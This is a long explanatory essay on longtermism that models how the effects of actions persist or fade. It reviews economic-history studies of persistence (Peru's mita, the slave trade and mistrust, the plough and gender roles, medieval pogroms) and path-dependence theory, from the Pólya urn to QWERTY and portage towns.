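# How much present actions durably shape the long-run future: the evidence

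## What it takes for an action to have lasting effects

Moral philosophy, economic history and the study of technology all bear on whether anything people do now will still make a difference centuries or millennia from now, and whether anyone can tell in advance which actions will. Much of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect decisions about it to settle who holds power, and to what ends, for a very long time. Others think that nearly all effects eventually disappear, or that nobody can foresee long-run effects well enough to act on them.

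The stakes depend on how large the future could be. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now. If ten billion people live in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. They consider a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system that would reduce the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected future people, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. Such reasoning leads many to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly, or in many important cases, on effects on the far future.

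The calculation depends on the moral premise that it is a loss if future people never come to exist, which Greaves and colleagues acknowledge some moral theories reject. It also depends on the factual premise that averting the impact makes a lasting difference, because an action whose effects are gone in fifty years gains no value from the billion years that follow.

### Measures of a lasting difference

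William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) divides the long-run value of an event into three measures. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it holds. Persistence is how long the state lasts. Contingency is how far the state depended on particular actions and would not have come about anyway. A state can be very persistent without being very contingent. The glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, died out about 12,000 years ago, and their absence may last until the end of the universe, but MacAskill guesses that if the hunters who killed the last of them had not, some other group would have. The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, since nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written it.

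*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines the three measures so that their product is the value an event adds. Persistence is how long the state lasts if the event happens. Contingency is the fraction of that time due to the event, and significance is the average value per year of this extra time.

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to buy a disused railway line and open it as a footpath. The path would give residents 10,000 hours of walking a year for 100 years. If the council declined, a future council would open the same path 30 years later, and it would close on the same date. Significance is then 10,000 hours a year, persistence is 100 years, and contingency is 0.3, because only 30 of the 100 years depend on the purchase. Multiplying the three shows that the purchase adds 300,000 hours of walking. Ignoring the future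 council would raise the estimate to one million.

When a state's value changes over time, significance is the average value over only the periods that an event adds. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a state worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. The state would have held in the middle two anyway, and an event extends it to all four. Persistence is four periods, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of the two added periods, rather than 3.75, the average of all four. The product is 9, which is also the sum of the values in the two added periods. The three-way split is useful when only rough estimates are available and events differ in value by factors of thousands. However, multiplying a best guess for each measure does not in general give the expected value of the whole, because the expected value of a product is usually not the product of the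 expected values.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, starts from a slightly different picture. Someone tries to put the world into a state S when it would otherwise have been in the opposite state, not-S, hoping that the world will stay in S when it would otherwise have stayed in not-S. The value of trying depends on four conditions:

- Importance: S is significantly better than not-S at any given time. In the town, a year with the path is better than a year without it.
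- Tractability: the action significantly raises the probability of S. A residents' campaign might raise the chance that the council buys the line by ten percentage points.
- Persistence: once S holds, it is unlikely to end in any given year. Future councils rarely close footpaths.
- Complement persistence: not-S would also have lasted. If a developer would have built houses on the line, the town would have gone without its path for generations. If the land would have lain idle, any later council could have bought it.

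Importance corresponds closely to significance. Contingency, once it takes probabilities into account, covers both tractability (whether the campaign swung the vote) and complement persistence (how long the town would have gone without a path otherwise). It helps to separate these two because the evidence for them is different. A close vote is good evidence that the campaign swung the result, but almost no evidence about whether the next council would have approved the path anyway.

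An action can also meet three of the conditions and still be worthless because its effect does not matter to anyone. Tarsney points out that a person who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years and would not have been there otherwise.

### How a difference shrinks

A simple formula joins persistence to complement persistence. Let r be the hazard rate of the state, meaning the chance per year that it ends while it still holds. Let q be the chance per year that the state would arise anyway, in a world where nobody had brought it about. Now compare two towns, one that bought the railway line and one that did not, and let both hazards run. In either town, the probability P of having a path changes at the rate −rP + q(1 − P): existing paths close, and towns without paths acquire them. Subtracting one town's equation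 from the other's removes the constant q, and the gap between the two probabilities then shrinks at a rate of r + q. After t years the gap is

exp(−(r + q)t).

If the state is worth v per year, adding up the gap over all future years gives a total of

v / (r + q).

An event of either kind makes the two histories converge. If a future government closes all such paths, neither town has one, and if it builds them everywhere, both do. Either way, the council's decision no longer affects whether there is a path. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events and combines both kinds into a single rate. An action that only raises the probability of the state counts for a proportionate share of the total, so the campaign that added ten percentage points counts for a tenth of it.

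If r and q are both 0.5% a year, half the difference is gone after about 69 years, and the action yields a total of 100 years of benefit. Counting only the hazard to the path itself would give 200 years. If r + q is one in a million a year, the half-life is about 693,000 years and the total is a million years of benefit.

| Yearly chance that the state ends (r) | Yearly chance that it would arise anyway (q) | Half-life of the difference | Difference left after 1,000 years | Total, in years of benefit |
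|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 69 years | 0.005% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 139 years | 0.7% | 200 |
| 0 | 5% | 14 years | effectively none | 20 |
| 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |

Many inventions and discoveries fit the third row. Once made, they may never be lost, but if a rival would have made the same one about twenty years later, the inventor's contribution is about twenty years of use.

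A dispute about the abolition of slavery depends on the same quantity. MacAskill's book suggests that without the early abolitionists slavery might have survived to this day, and quotes *Moral Capital*, a history that treats the British antislavery movement as an accident that might never have happened. Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds this hard to believe, because in other rights movements many people seem to have reached the same ideas at around the same time. Plant adds that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that is a short time for an argument about the next million years. In the formula, an expected wait of 300 years means a q of one in 300, which limits the total to 300 years of benefit, however secure abolition proves to be. Plant's analogy with other movements is loose, and Plant disclaims any expertise as a historian,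 but the structure of the objection is sound, because showing that a change was good and permanent does not establish q.

The formula assumes that v, r and q stay constant. Tarsney models both a steady future confined to Earth and one in which value grows as humanity settles other stars. Uncertainty about the hazards matters even in the simple version. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r + q is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. The expected total is then 100,090 years, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Averaging the hazards first, to about 0.9% a year, would wrongly give about 111 years. As Tarsney notes, the lowest possible rate dominates at distant dates, because a difference that has survived that long is probably one of the durable ones. Two people can therefore agree that most differences vanish within a century and still disagree enormously about the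 expected value of an action, if only one of them allows a small chance of near-permanence.

### Fading and cancelling

Critics of longtermism often say that effects "wash out", which can mean two things. One is that effects fade, meaning that the real difference an action makes shrinks over time, as in the formula. The other is that they cancel, meaning that an action's possible good and bad long-run effects offset each other in expectation because nobody can tell which will occur.

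The footpath illustrates both fading and cancelling. Its effect on walking fades if the path closes, or if the town would soon have had one anyway. But the path also changes who meets whom and so, after a generation or two, which children are born. As those children have descendants, the distant population may come to consist of different people from those who would otherwise have lived. This effect need not fade, but there is no reason to expect these people to do more good than the people they replace. In the formula, fading means that r + q is large, while cancelling means that r + q is small but the expected value of v is zero.

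The literature uses "washing out" in different ways. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats "wash out" as a general objection to trying to improve the far future. David Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism*, a paper critical of longtermism, uses "washing out" only for something close to cancelling. Thorstad separately discusses rapid diminution, in which the probability of a long-run effect falls faster than its size grows, and supports it mainly with doubts about persistence. It is clearer to use "washing out" for both fading and cancelling, and to specify which one where the difference matters.

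The distinction between fading and cancelling matters because they call for different evidence. Data on how long past changes lasted are evidence about fading, but they are weak evidence about cancelling, which depends on whether anyone could have predicted the direction of those changes. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though. Tarsney argues that if people cannot make lasting improvements, the cause is more likely ignorance than lack of power. Someone who knew the objective chances attached to every possible action could write instructions for the world's key institutions and include enough correct predictions and new theorems to persuade them to follow the instructions. On that account, some fading also results from ignorance, since people choose fragile changes when they cannot tell which ones would last.

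### Path dependence, absorbing states and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on which of several possible early events occurred. Such an outcome is not necessarily permanent, because a later shock can undo it.

An absorbing state is one that, once entered, is never left. Greaves and colleagues compare it to a hole on a putting green, where a golf ball blown about by the wind keeps moving until it drops in and stays. They regard human extinction as an absorbing state. In the formula, q is zero for preventing extinction, because humanity would not come back. A q of zero does not guarantee an enormous total, however. If humanity then faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, surviving this century's asteroid would be worth 1,000 years of civilisation rather than a billion.

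Whether q is zero depends on what is supposed to last. Forethought estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation is more than half. It puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos at around half. If those civilisations would be as good as a human one, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. Forethought makes clear that these are guesses, but they show that complement persistence is open to question even in the case longtermists treat as the clearest.

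Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Forethought takes this definition from *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, a country's victory in a struggle for world dominance could count as lock-in even if its government later changed many times, provided the victory had ruled out most of the futures that were possible before. There is no sharp boundary between lock-in and strong, predictable path dependence.

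### Where the views part

There are five competing views on how large r and q are and whether anyone can know the sign of v. Many economic historians hold that historical events still shape societies centuries later, which would mean low hazard rates for at least some states of affairs. Researchers who study path dependence add that this happens because early choices fix later technologies, cities and norms. Sceptics reply that effects fade or cancel out, with a few possible exceptions such as extinction. A more radical group holds that even if some effects last, we cannot tell which actions are better in the long run, a condition philosophers call cluelessness. A fifth group holds that advanced AI will make lasting control possible, so past hazard rates are a poor guide to the future. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive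 work humans can, could enforce institutions without tiring or dying.

Some of these views are compatible. A historian can believe both that an old institution still depresses incomes today and that nobody at the time could have foreseen it. But the views disagree on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether the historical findings hold up under stricter statistical tests, since much of the case for persistence rests on those findings. The second is how long laws, constitutions and aid programmes keep their effects, which measures more directly the hazards facing deliberate action. The third is how well people can predict long-range effects, on which the charge of cluelessness partly depends. The fourth is whether control built on AI would last, which has no track record.

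## The view that historical events still shape societies centuries later

Many economic historians hold that events from hundreds of years ago still affect how much people earn, whom they trust and what work they think women should do. They claim that two groups that were once alike, only one of which lived through a particular event, still differ measurably long after the event ended.

If they are right, r + q can be very low even when nobody is trying to preserve the difference. Studies of this kind are useful evidence on that combined rate because they compare affected places with unaffected ones. A gap that remains after 200 years is evidence about both r and q, whereas the age of an old law is evidence only about r.

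### How a persistence study works

*Persistence* (Sevilla 2021), a review of seven papers in this literature, describes an ideal study as having three steps. Researchers first measure a past event and a present-day outcome for the same places or peoples. They then run a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with exposure to the event while holding constant other recorded differences, such as climate or income. To compare results, they often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. An effect of 0.2 means that a place whose exposure is one standard deviation higher than another's has an outcome 0.2 standard deviations higher.

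A correlation alone may mislead, because the places may have differed before the event. The second step is therefore to look for a natural experiment, a historical accident that assigned places or people to different conditions almost at random. Researchers can use an arbitrary border or an instrument, which is a factor that made exposure more or less likely and affects the outcome only through that exposure.

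The third step is to find out how the effect persists. An old event might matter today because it left behind weak courts or poor roads, or because parents taught their children different values. Studying children of immigrants helps separate these explanations, because they grow up with the schools, laws and employers of one country but their families come from many. If their attitudes still vary with what happened to their distant ancestors, families have probably passed down some of the effect.

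### Forced labour in Peru

The Spanish government imposed the mita, a system of forced labour, on parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica, a journey of up to 1,000 kilometres each way. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, treated the edge of this region as a natural experiment. She used regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below a threshold, to compare districts just inside the boundary, where every community owed the same share of its men, with districts just outside it, where none owed any.

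The comparison is fair only if the two sides were similar before the mita began. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and ethnicity change abruptly, so Dell studied only a stretch in southern Peru where they do not. Just before the mita, Spanish officials had assessed how much tax each district could pay. Near this stretch, their assessments did not differ significantly between the two sides, and neither did the shares of men, women and boys in the population.

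In 2001, households inside the old boundary consumed about 25% less than households outside it. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren inside the boundary, in a region where about 40% of children are stunted. The consumption result is less secure. The survey covered only about a thousand households within 50 kilometres of the boundary, and when Dell controlled for location in the most flexible way, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. The stunting result is based on the heights of more than 100,000 children and held up in nearly all of Dell's main specifications.

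Dell attributes the gap to differences in land ownership. When the mita began, Spaniards had not yet established large estates, known as haciendas, in the region. The colonial government then discouraged haciendas inside the boundary, because their owners competed with the mines for workers, and protected communal landholding instead. By 1689 the districts inside had about one hacienda each. Dell estimates that they would have had about eleven more without the mita. After independence Peru abolished communal tenure but gave peasants no enforceable titles, and land seizures, revolts and cattle theft followed. Outside the boundary, landowners had secure titles and lobbied successfully for roads, though Dell offers the link from secure estates to roads as a hypothesis. The government broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but the roads remained, and farmers on that side are still more likely to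 sell part of their crop.

On this account the difference changed form as it persisted, and the formula for a shrinking difference suggests the same. If the gap in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, had narrowed by 1% a year after 1812, only about 15% of it would have remained in 2001. A 25% shortfall in 2001 would then imply that in 1812 households inside the boundary consumed about a seventh as much as their neighbours. People near subsistence could hardly have lived on that. Either the gap closed far more slowly or it widened after the mita ended, as Dell's history of land seizures and road-building would suggest.

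Migration may explain part of today's gap between mita districts and their neighbours. Many people fled the mita while it was in force. In 1689, 52.5% of the people in 14 districts outside the boundary had ancestors whom the authorities had assigned to another district, compared with 35% in 15 districts inside. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found that mita districts today have 47% fewer surnames than their neighbours, which they interpret as a result of historical migration. If those who left were unusually able or healthy, and passed these traits on, some of the gap is due to who moved rather than what happened to land.

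Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, dispute the finding itself. They followed 500 indigenous settlements across Peru from the 1570s on. Settlements subject to forced labour under the mita lost more people than others in the first century but recovered before independence, and Abad and Maurer found no later effect on population, landownership, literacy, roads or night-time light, a common proxy for economic activity. They also deny that a boundary separated affected communities from exempt ones. Dell assigned modern districts to the mita by colonial province, but the provinces had no stable borders, and the settlement records show that the two kinds of community were intermingled.

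Careless labelling of districts would usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one, so this criticism does not by itself explain why children are shorter on one side of the boundary. The outcomes that Abad and Maurer list also do not include consumption or height. But if there was no sharp boundary, Dell's comparison is much less like random assignment, and the gap could reflect some other difference between provinces. Abad and Maurer report that Dell disagrees with their interpretation, and the question remains open.

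### Mistrust after the slave trade

Dell's explanation relies on land and roads, which stay in place. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, looked for an effect that people carry with them. Early in the slave trade, raiders and armies took most of the captives. Later, people began to kidnap, trick and sell their own neighbours and relatives. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom. Just over 40% had been kidnapped, just under 25% had been captured in war, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. Nunn and Wantchekon hypothesise that mistrust became a useful habit in these conditions and that parents went on teaching it after the danger had passed.

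In a 2005 survey, about 21,700 people in 17 African countries reported how far they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council and others. Researchers compared their answers with estimates of how many people slave traders had shipped from each respondent's ethnic group across the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, relative to the group's land area. Groups whose losses were one standard deviation higher had trust about 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. The effect is clear but small compared with everything else that affects trust. Slave exports account for roughly 1% of the variation in trust in neighbours.

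The obvious worry is that less trusting societies were more likely to sell people in the first place. Nunn and Wantchekon controlled for malaria, early cities, colonial railways, missions and much else, and then estimated how much the characteristics that nobody had recorded would have to matter. Let β<sub>R</sub> be the size of the estimated effect with few or no controls and β<sub>F</sub> its size with the full set. The ratio

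β<sub>F</sub> / (β<sub>R</sub> − β<sub>F</sub>)

is large when adding controls barely moves the estimate. For trust in neighbours, the controls reduced the effect from about 0.20 to 0.16, which gives a ratio of about four. Unrecorded differences would therefore have to matter four times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole effect away. Across all five measures of trust and several sets of controls, the ratio ran from 2.6 to 11.5. The argument is only as good as its assumption that the recorded characteristics are a fair guide to the unrecorded ones.

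Nunn and Wantchekon's natural experiment is stronger evidence. Traders bought slaves at the coast, so groups that lived nearer to it lost more people. Most of the regions in the study had no overseas trade before the slave trade, so there are few other ways that living near the sea could have affected trust. When Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast as an instrument, they found effects at least as large as in their earlier estimates. They also checked whether living near the sea makes people less trusting in general, and found no such pattern in ten Asian countries or in a sample from Britain, Norway, Sweden and Chile.

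To separate the effects of beliefs from those of surroundings, they studied the 45% of respondents who no longer lived where their ancestors had. Each of these people has one history of exposure through their ethnic group and another through the place where they now live. For trust in neighbours, the coefficient was −0.18 on the ancestors' exposure and −0.05 on the place's exposure. The ancestral effect was about twice as large or more for every measure of trust. People who had moved away from a heavily raided region kept most of the mistrust even though they no longer lived under its courts and officials.

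### The plough and women's work

Around 2000, the share of people who agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested an explanation for such differences that the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with minding small children, whereas farming with a hoe is easier to interrupt. Boserup argued that where farmers used ploughs, men worked the fields, women worked at home, and people came to regard this arrangement as natural.

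Alesina and colleagues first checked ethnographic records of hundreds of pre-industrial societies and found that women did a markedly smaller share of the farm work where people used the plough. They then matched 7,612 present-day language groups to these older societies to estimate what fraction of each country's population descends from plough users. In countries one standard deviation higher on this measure, women's labour force participation in 2000 was 5.9 percentage points lower, the share of firms with a female owner was 7.2 points lower, and women's share of parliamentary seats was 2.3 points lower. These gaps are between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation in each outcome. The result for parliaments is the most fragile, because it is statistically significant only when the researchers control for national income.

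Societies that already favoured male authority might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To rule this out, Alesina and colleagues used the soil and climate of each group's ancestral land as an instrument. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers must prepare a lot of land for them in a short time. The two sets of cereals feed similar numbers of people and are used similarly in cooking. Groups whose ancestral land suited wheat better than millet were more likely to have used the plough, and they tend to have less equal gender roles today.

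The third step in the argument is evidence from the children of immigrants. Among people born and raised in Europe or the United States, those whose ancestors used the plough held less egalitarian views about men and women, and the women among them were less likely to work. They did not grow up in their ancestral countries, so the laws and employers there cannot explain these differences.

A common objection is that Europeans ploughed for centuries and now have some of the most equal societies in the world. Alesina and colleagues reply that this conflicts with their finding less than it seems to, since the United States, despite its wealth, ranked only 47th of 181 countries for women's labour force participation in 2000. They concede that the plough cannot explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used it. Much of the global correlation comes from comparing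 a few large regions, because most of sub-Saharan Africa used the hoe, but the relationship held when they compared districts within the same country.

Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that gender roles in Western countries changed a great deal in the later twentieth century. Their plough study is evidence about the differences between countries, which can persist even while gender roles change in all of them.

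### Anti-Semitism over six centuries

*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) covers the longest span in the group, comparing German towns across some 600 years. When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in 1348–50, many townspeople blamed Jews and massacred them, though Voigtländer and Voth point out that many Jewish communities elsewhere escaped. The researchers took a pogrom in these years as a sign that a town was strongly anti-Semitic and asked whether it predicted behaviour in the twentieth century.

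Medieval pogroms predicted later anti-Semitism on every measure Voigtländer and Voth examined. Towns with medieval pogroms saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s and cast more votes for the Nazi Party. After 1933 they had higher deportation rates, and their synagogues were more likely to be damaged or destroyed in the Night of Broken Glass in 1938. Their inhabitants also wrote more anti-Jewish letters to the editor of *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. Local accidents are a less likely explanation for a pattern across such different outcomes, since deportation depended on officials while writing to a newspaper was a private choice. Voigtländer and Voth also tested whether these towns were more politically extreme or more tolerant of violence in general, and found that neither explained the pattern.

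The pogroms indicate attitudes that already existed, and they did not occur in towns at random. The study therefore supports a claim about persistence (a local hatred can last for centuries) more than one about contingency. It does not establish that preventing a town's massacre in 1349 would have made the town any kinder in 1933, because the attitudes behind the massacre might have survived anyway.

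### How values pass down

Nunn and Wantchekon, like Alesina and colleagues, draw on evolutionary anthropology to explain why people keep a belief after the conditions that produced it have gone. Working out the best action in every situation takes effort, so people rely on rules of thumb, many of which they learn from their parents. Rules that work well spread. A rule such as "do not trust strangers" applies in so many situations that people rarely test it again, and it can persist after it stops being useful.

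Institutions can reinforce such a rule. A society that thinks women belong at home may give them weaker property rights and less parental leave, which makes working outside the home harder and the belief easier to hold. It may also specialise in industries that need physical strength, with the same result. Nunn and Wantchekon describe a similar loop for trust, in which mistrustful parents raise mistrustful children. When these children become voters, they choose weaker legal institutions, under which people cheat more, so mistrust is justified in the next generation too.

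How long an effect can last depends greatly on whether such a loop exists. If it does, the old event has moved the society into a stable condition, and the difference may continue until a new shock breaks it; otherwise the difference is just slow to disappear. Nunn and Wantchekon cannot tell which describes Africa. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years and ended only about a century before the survey, they observe, so its effect on trust may be temporary but not yet over. They cite research on Germany, where people in the formerly communist East still favoured government intervention more than people in the West after reunification in 1990. That research expected the difference, produced by 45 years of division, to vanish within 20 to 40 years. Nunn and Wantchekon also mention the possibility that no learning was involved, and that slavers captured the more trusting people and left the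 less trusting behind.

Culture persists more in some populations than in others. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested the same evolutionary models' prediction that tradition should matter less to people whose ancestors lived in changeable surroundings, where one generation's habits often failed the next. They measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from 500 to 1900. Populations whose ancestors lived with more variation attach less importance to tradition today, and their customs have persisted less. Voigtländer and Voth found a similar pattern among German towns, where medieval anti-Semitism predicted later behaviour less well in cities with much trade or immigration. Both findings suggest that cultural traits disappear faster when people meet new conditions or new neighbours more often. If so, modern societies should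 lose cultural traits faster than medieval ones did.

### How large the effects are

These studies make a stronger case together than any one does alone. They cover different continents and outcomes and use dissimilar natural experiments (a border, a coastline, the suitability of soil for wheat), so no single flaw in reasoning or data collection is likely to explain all their results. But they may share a statistical weakness. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly 2019) warns that nearby places tend to resemble each other, which can make chance patterns look like strong evidence.

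Sevilla combined the results of the seven papers, which include the studies of mistrust, the plough and the pogroms but not Dell's. In the correlational analyses, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. In the analyses that used natural experiments, the figure was about 0.11. Sevilla calls both averages naive and concludes that the papers provide moderate evidence of long-run causal effects that pass through families.

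An effect of 0.11 standard deviations leaves most present-day variation unexplained. In a simple regression, the share of variation a variable explains is the square of its effect in standard deviations. That share is about 8% for the correlational figure and a little over 1% for the causal one. Even so, 1% of the variation in an attitude across a continent is a large legacy for one event to have centuries later.

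The averages probably overstate the lasting effect of a typical event. Sevilla reviewed these papers because William MacAskill was considering citing them in *What We Owe the Future*, so they were already prominent examples of persistence. Researchers also tend to study events they expect to have left a legacy, and journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones.

Sevilla could not determine whether such effects usually shrink, hold steady or grow, which is the most important question for the very long run. Most of the studies compare one past event with one recent period. Estimating a rate of decline requires measuring the same difference at several dates, and surveys of trust or gender attitudes do not go back far enough. Dell's figures on haciendas are a rare exception. The mita's estimated effect on the share of the rural population living on these estates was somewhat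 smaller in 1940 than in 1845, although the gap in living standards may have been growing over the same period.

### Effects that nobody intended

Economists who study persistence do not claim that anyone foresaw these effects. Spanish officials wanted silver, slave traders wanted profit and early farmers wanted grain. Scholars discovered the consequences centuries later by searching for them with modern data. Abad and Maurer observe that the field has no general theory to predict which institutions will have effects that outlast them. Without such a theory, the findings establish that some differences last but give little help in choosing actions that will have lasting effects.

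They are even less help in predicting the direction of an effect. The colonial authorities protected communal land inside the mita boundary partly because they hoped to halt the collapse of the indigenous population. A well-meaning observer in 1600 would probably have welcomed this policy and disapproved of the large estates outside the boundary. If Dell is right, the estates left later generations better off, because their owners secured roads and kept an extractive state at a distance. The observer could have correctly predicted that the policy would matter 400 years later and still been wrong about whether it would help.

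The time spans are also short by the standards of longtermism. If a difference lost only half its size over the 600 years between the Black Death and the Nazi period, the combined rate r + q would be about 0.12% a year. If it kept shrinking at that rate, its total effect over all future time would equal about 870 years at full strength. To reach the millions of years in some longtermist calculations, it would have to shrink thousands of times more slowly, and no historical dataset is long enough to detect a rate that low.

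## The view that early choices fix later technologies, cities and norms

Economists who study path dependence argue that some processes strengthen whatever happens to get ahead, so a small early advantage can grow into a large and lasting one. They start from this mechanism, whereas the researchers who studied forced labour, the slave trade, the plough and medieval pogroms started from an old event and searched for its traces. If the economists are right, an observer could recognise the situations in which choices will last, even without knowing where they will lead.

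### Increasing returns

A choice has increasing returns if each person who makes it gives the next person more reason to do the same. One cause is sunk costs, or money that can't be recovered. A railway company that has laid its track compares the full cost of a new system with only the running cost of the old one. Another cause is learning, because a popular technology becomes cheaper or better as makers and users gain experience with it. A third is network effects, which make a product worth more to each user when others use it. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains more from a gauge that more of its connecting lines share. Finally, people sometimes care more about making the same choice as everyone else than about which choice it is, as with driving on the left or the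 right.

Decreasing returns have the opposite effect. As a beach fills up, new arrivals prefer another one, and the first beach loses its early lead.

### The Pólya urn

A game shows how an early accident can have a permanent effect. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two players who start with identical urns will usually end with quite different shares, although the rules give neither colour an advantage.

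If the urn holds R red balls out of N, the expected share of red after the next draw is

(R/N) × (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − R/N) × R/(N + 1) = R/N.

The best forecast of the final share is therefore always the present share. Before the first draw it is 1/2. A red first draw leaves two red balls and one black, which raises the forecast to 2/3, while a black one lowers it to 1/3, a difference of 33 percentage points. After a hundred draws the urn holds 102 balls, and the colour of the next ball drawn changes the forecast by about one percentage point (1/103).

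In the formula for a shrinking difference, r + q is zero here, so the gap that opens with the first draw is, on average, just as wide after a million draws. A player who could choose the first ball would also know which way the choice would push the result, so the effect would neither fade nor cancel out.

The gap lasts because the chance of drawing each colour exactly equals its share of the urn. If the feedback were weaker, the urn would drift back to half red and half black whatever the first draw was, and if it were stronger, one colour would eventually be drawn almost every time. Evidence that a process has some positive feedback is therefore not enough to show that early events have permanent effects.

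### Competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) analysed a market in which buyers with different tastes arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose half the buyers get 5 units more value from technology A and the other half get 5 units more from B. Each past purchase of a technology adds 1 unit to its value for everyone. At first buyers follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random with each purchase. Once A is six purchases ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, and every later purchase widens the lead. One of the two technologies is certain to get six ahead eventually, after 36 purchases on average.

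In this example, each purchase before that point raises or lowers A's chance of winning by one-twelfth, or about 8 percentage points. Later purchases have no effect on which technology wins, so influence ends suddenly instead of declining gradually as it does in the urn.

Arthur concluded that nobody could predict the winner from the usual knowledge of supply and demand. He also concluded that the winner need not be the more efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies might not dislodge it. In the example, if A were 100 purchases ahead, a government would have to offer more than 95 units per purchase to persuade even people who prefer B to buy it. The market can settle on A even when B would have improved faster with use, because each buyer considers only what the technologies offer now. Foresight may make this outcome more likely, since people who expect A to win have another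 reason to choose it.

Arthur's earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), emphasised that small events do not always average out. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected it, but Silicon Valley had embraced the theory by the 1990s because software and networks fit its assumptions well.

Arthur's model does not include the arrival of a third technology that makes both rivals obsolete. VHS defeated Betamax in home video recorders, but discs and then streaming replaced VHS within a few decades. If Betamax had won, the present would probably look much the same. Even complete lock-in among existing options lasts only until someone invents a better one, which can happen soon.

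### The QWERTY keyboard

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the keyboard the best-known example of path dependence. The QWERTY layout appeared on typewriters in the 1870s. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a rival layout that he claimed was much faster, but it never caught on. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page that promotes the rival layout, attributes this to people's reluctance to retrain and to change the layout on every machine they use.

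Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse. Much of the case against it relied on a 1944 US Navy study of 14 typists. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists who retrained on Dvorak in that study became up to 75% faster, but a US government test in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient, and later research found little or no advantage for Dvorak. A critique on Yarchive, a collection of old internet posts, points out that the Navy compared the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but the QWERTY group's average speeds over the first four and last four days, which would make the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller.

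Liebowitz and Margolis's objection concerns efficiency. An essay on path dependence at FindLaw, a legal reference site, defines lock-in in this literature as being stuck with something worse than the available alternatives. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only that fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Their objection is compatible with the persistence of QWERTY, which has lasted about 150 years, and a different layout might have lasted as long if it had come first. But if the layouts are equally good, v is close to zero, so even a permanent difference between them has almost no value.

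The objection also suggests that v and r are related. If retraining really made typists 75% faster, an employer would have a strong reason to switch because it would quickly recover the cost. People have a motive to end large, obvious losses, so the accidents that last longest in markets may tend to be those that matter least. Large losses can still persist when the people who would gain from a change cannot act together or have no power to act.

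### Towns at old portage sites

Cities provide better evidence than keyboards, because there are many of them and researchers can observe what happens when the original reason for a city disappears. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied places in the United States where rapids once forced traders to unload their boats and carry the cargo overland, which is called portage. Many of these places lie on the fall line, where rivers drop from the uplands to the coastal plain of the South and East. Richmond, Virginia, grew up at the falls of the James River, where small boats bringing tobacco from upstream met ocean-going ships that could sail no further up the river.

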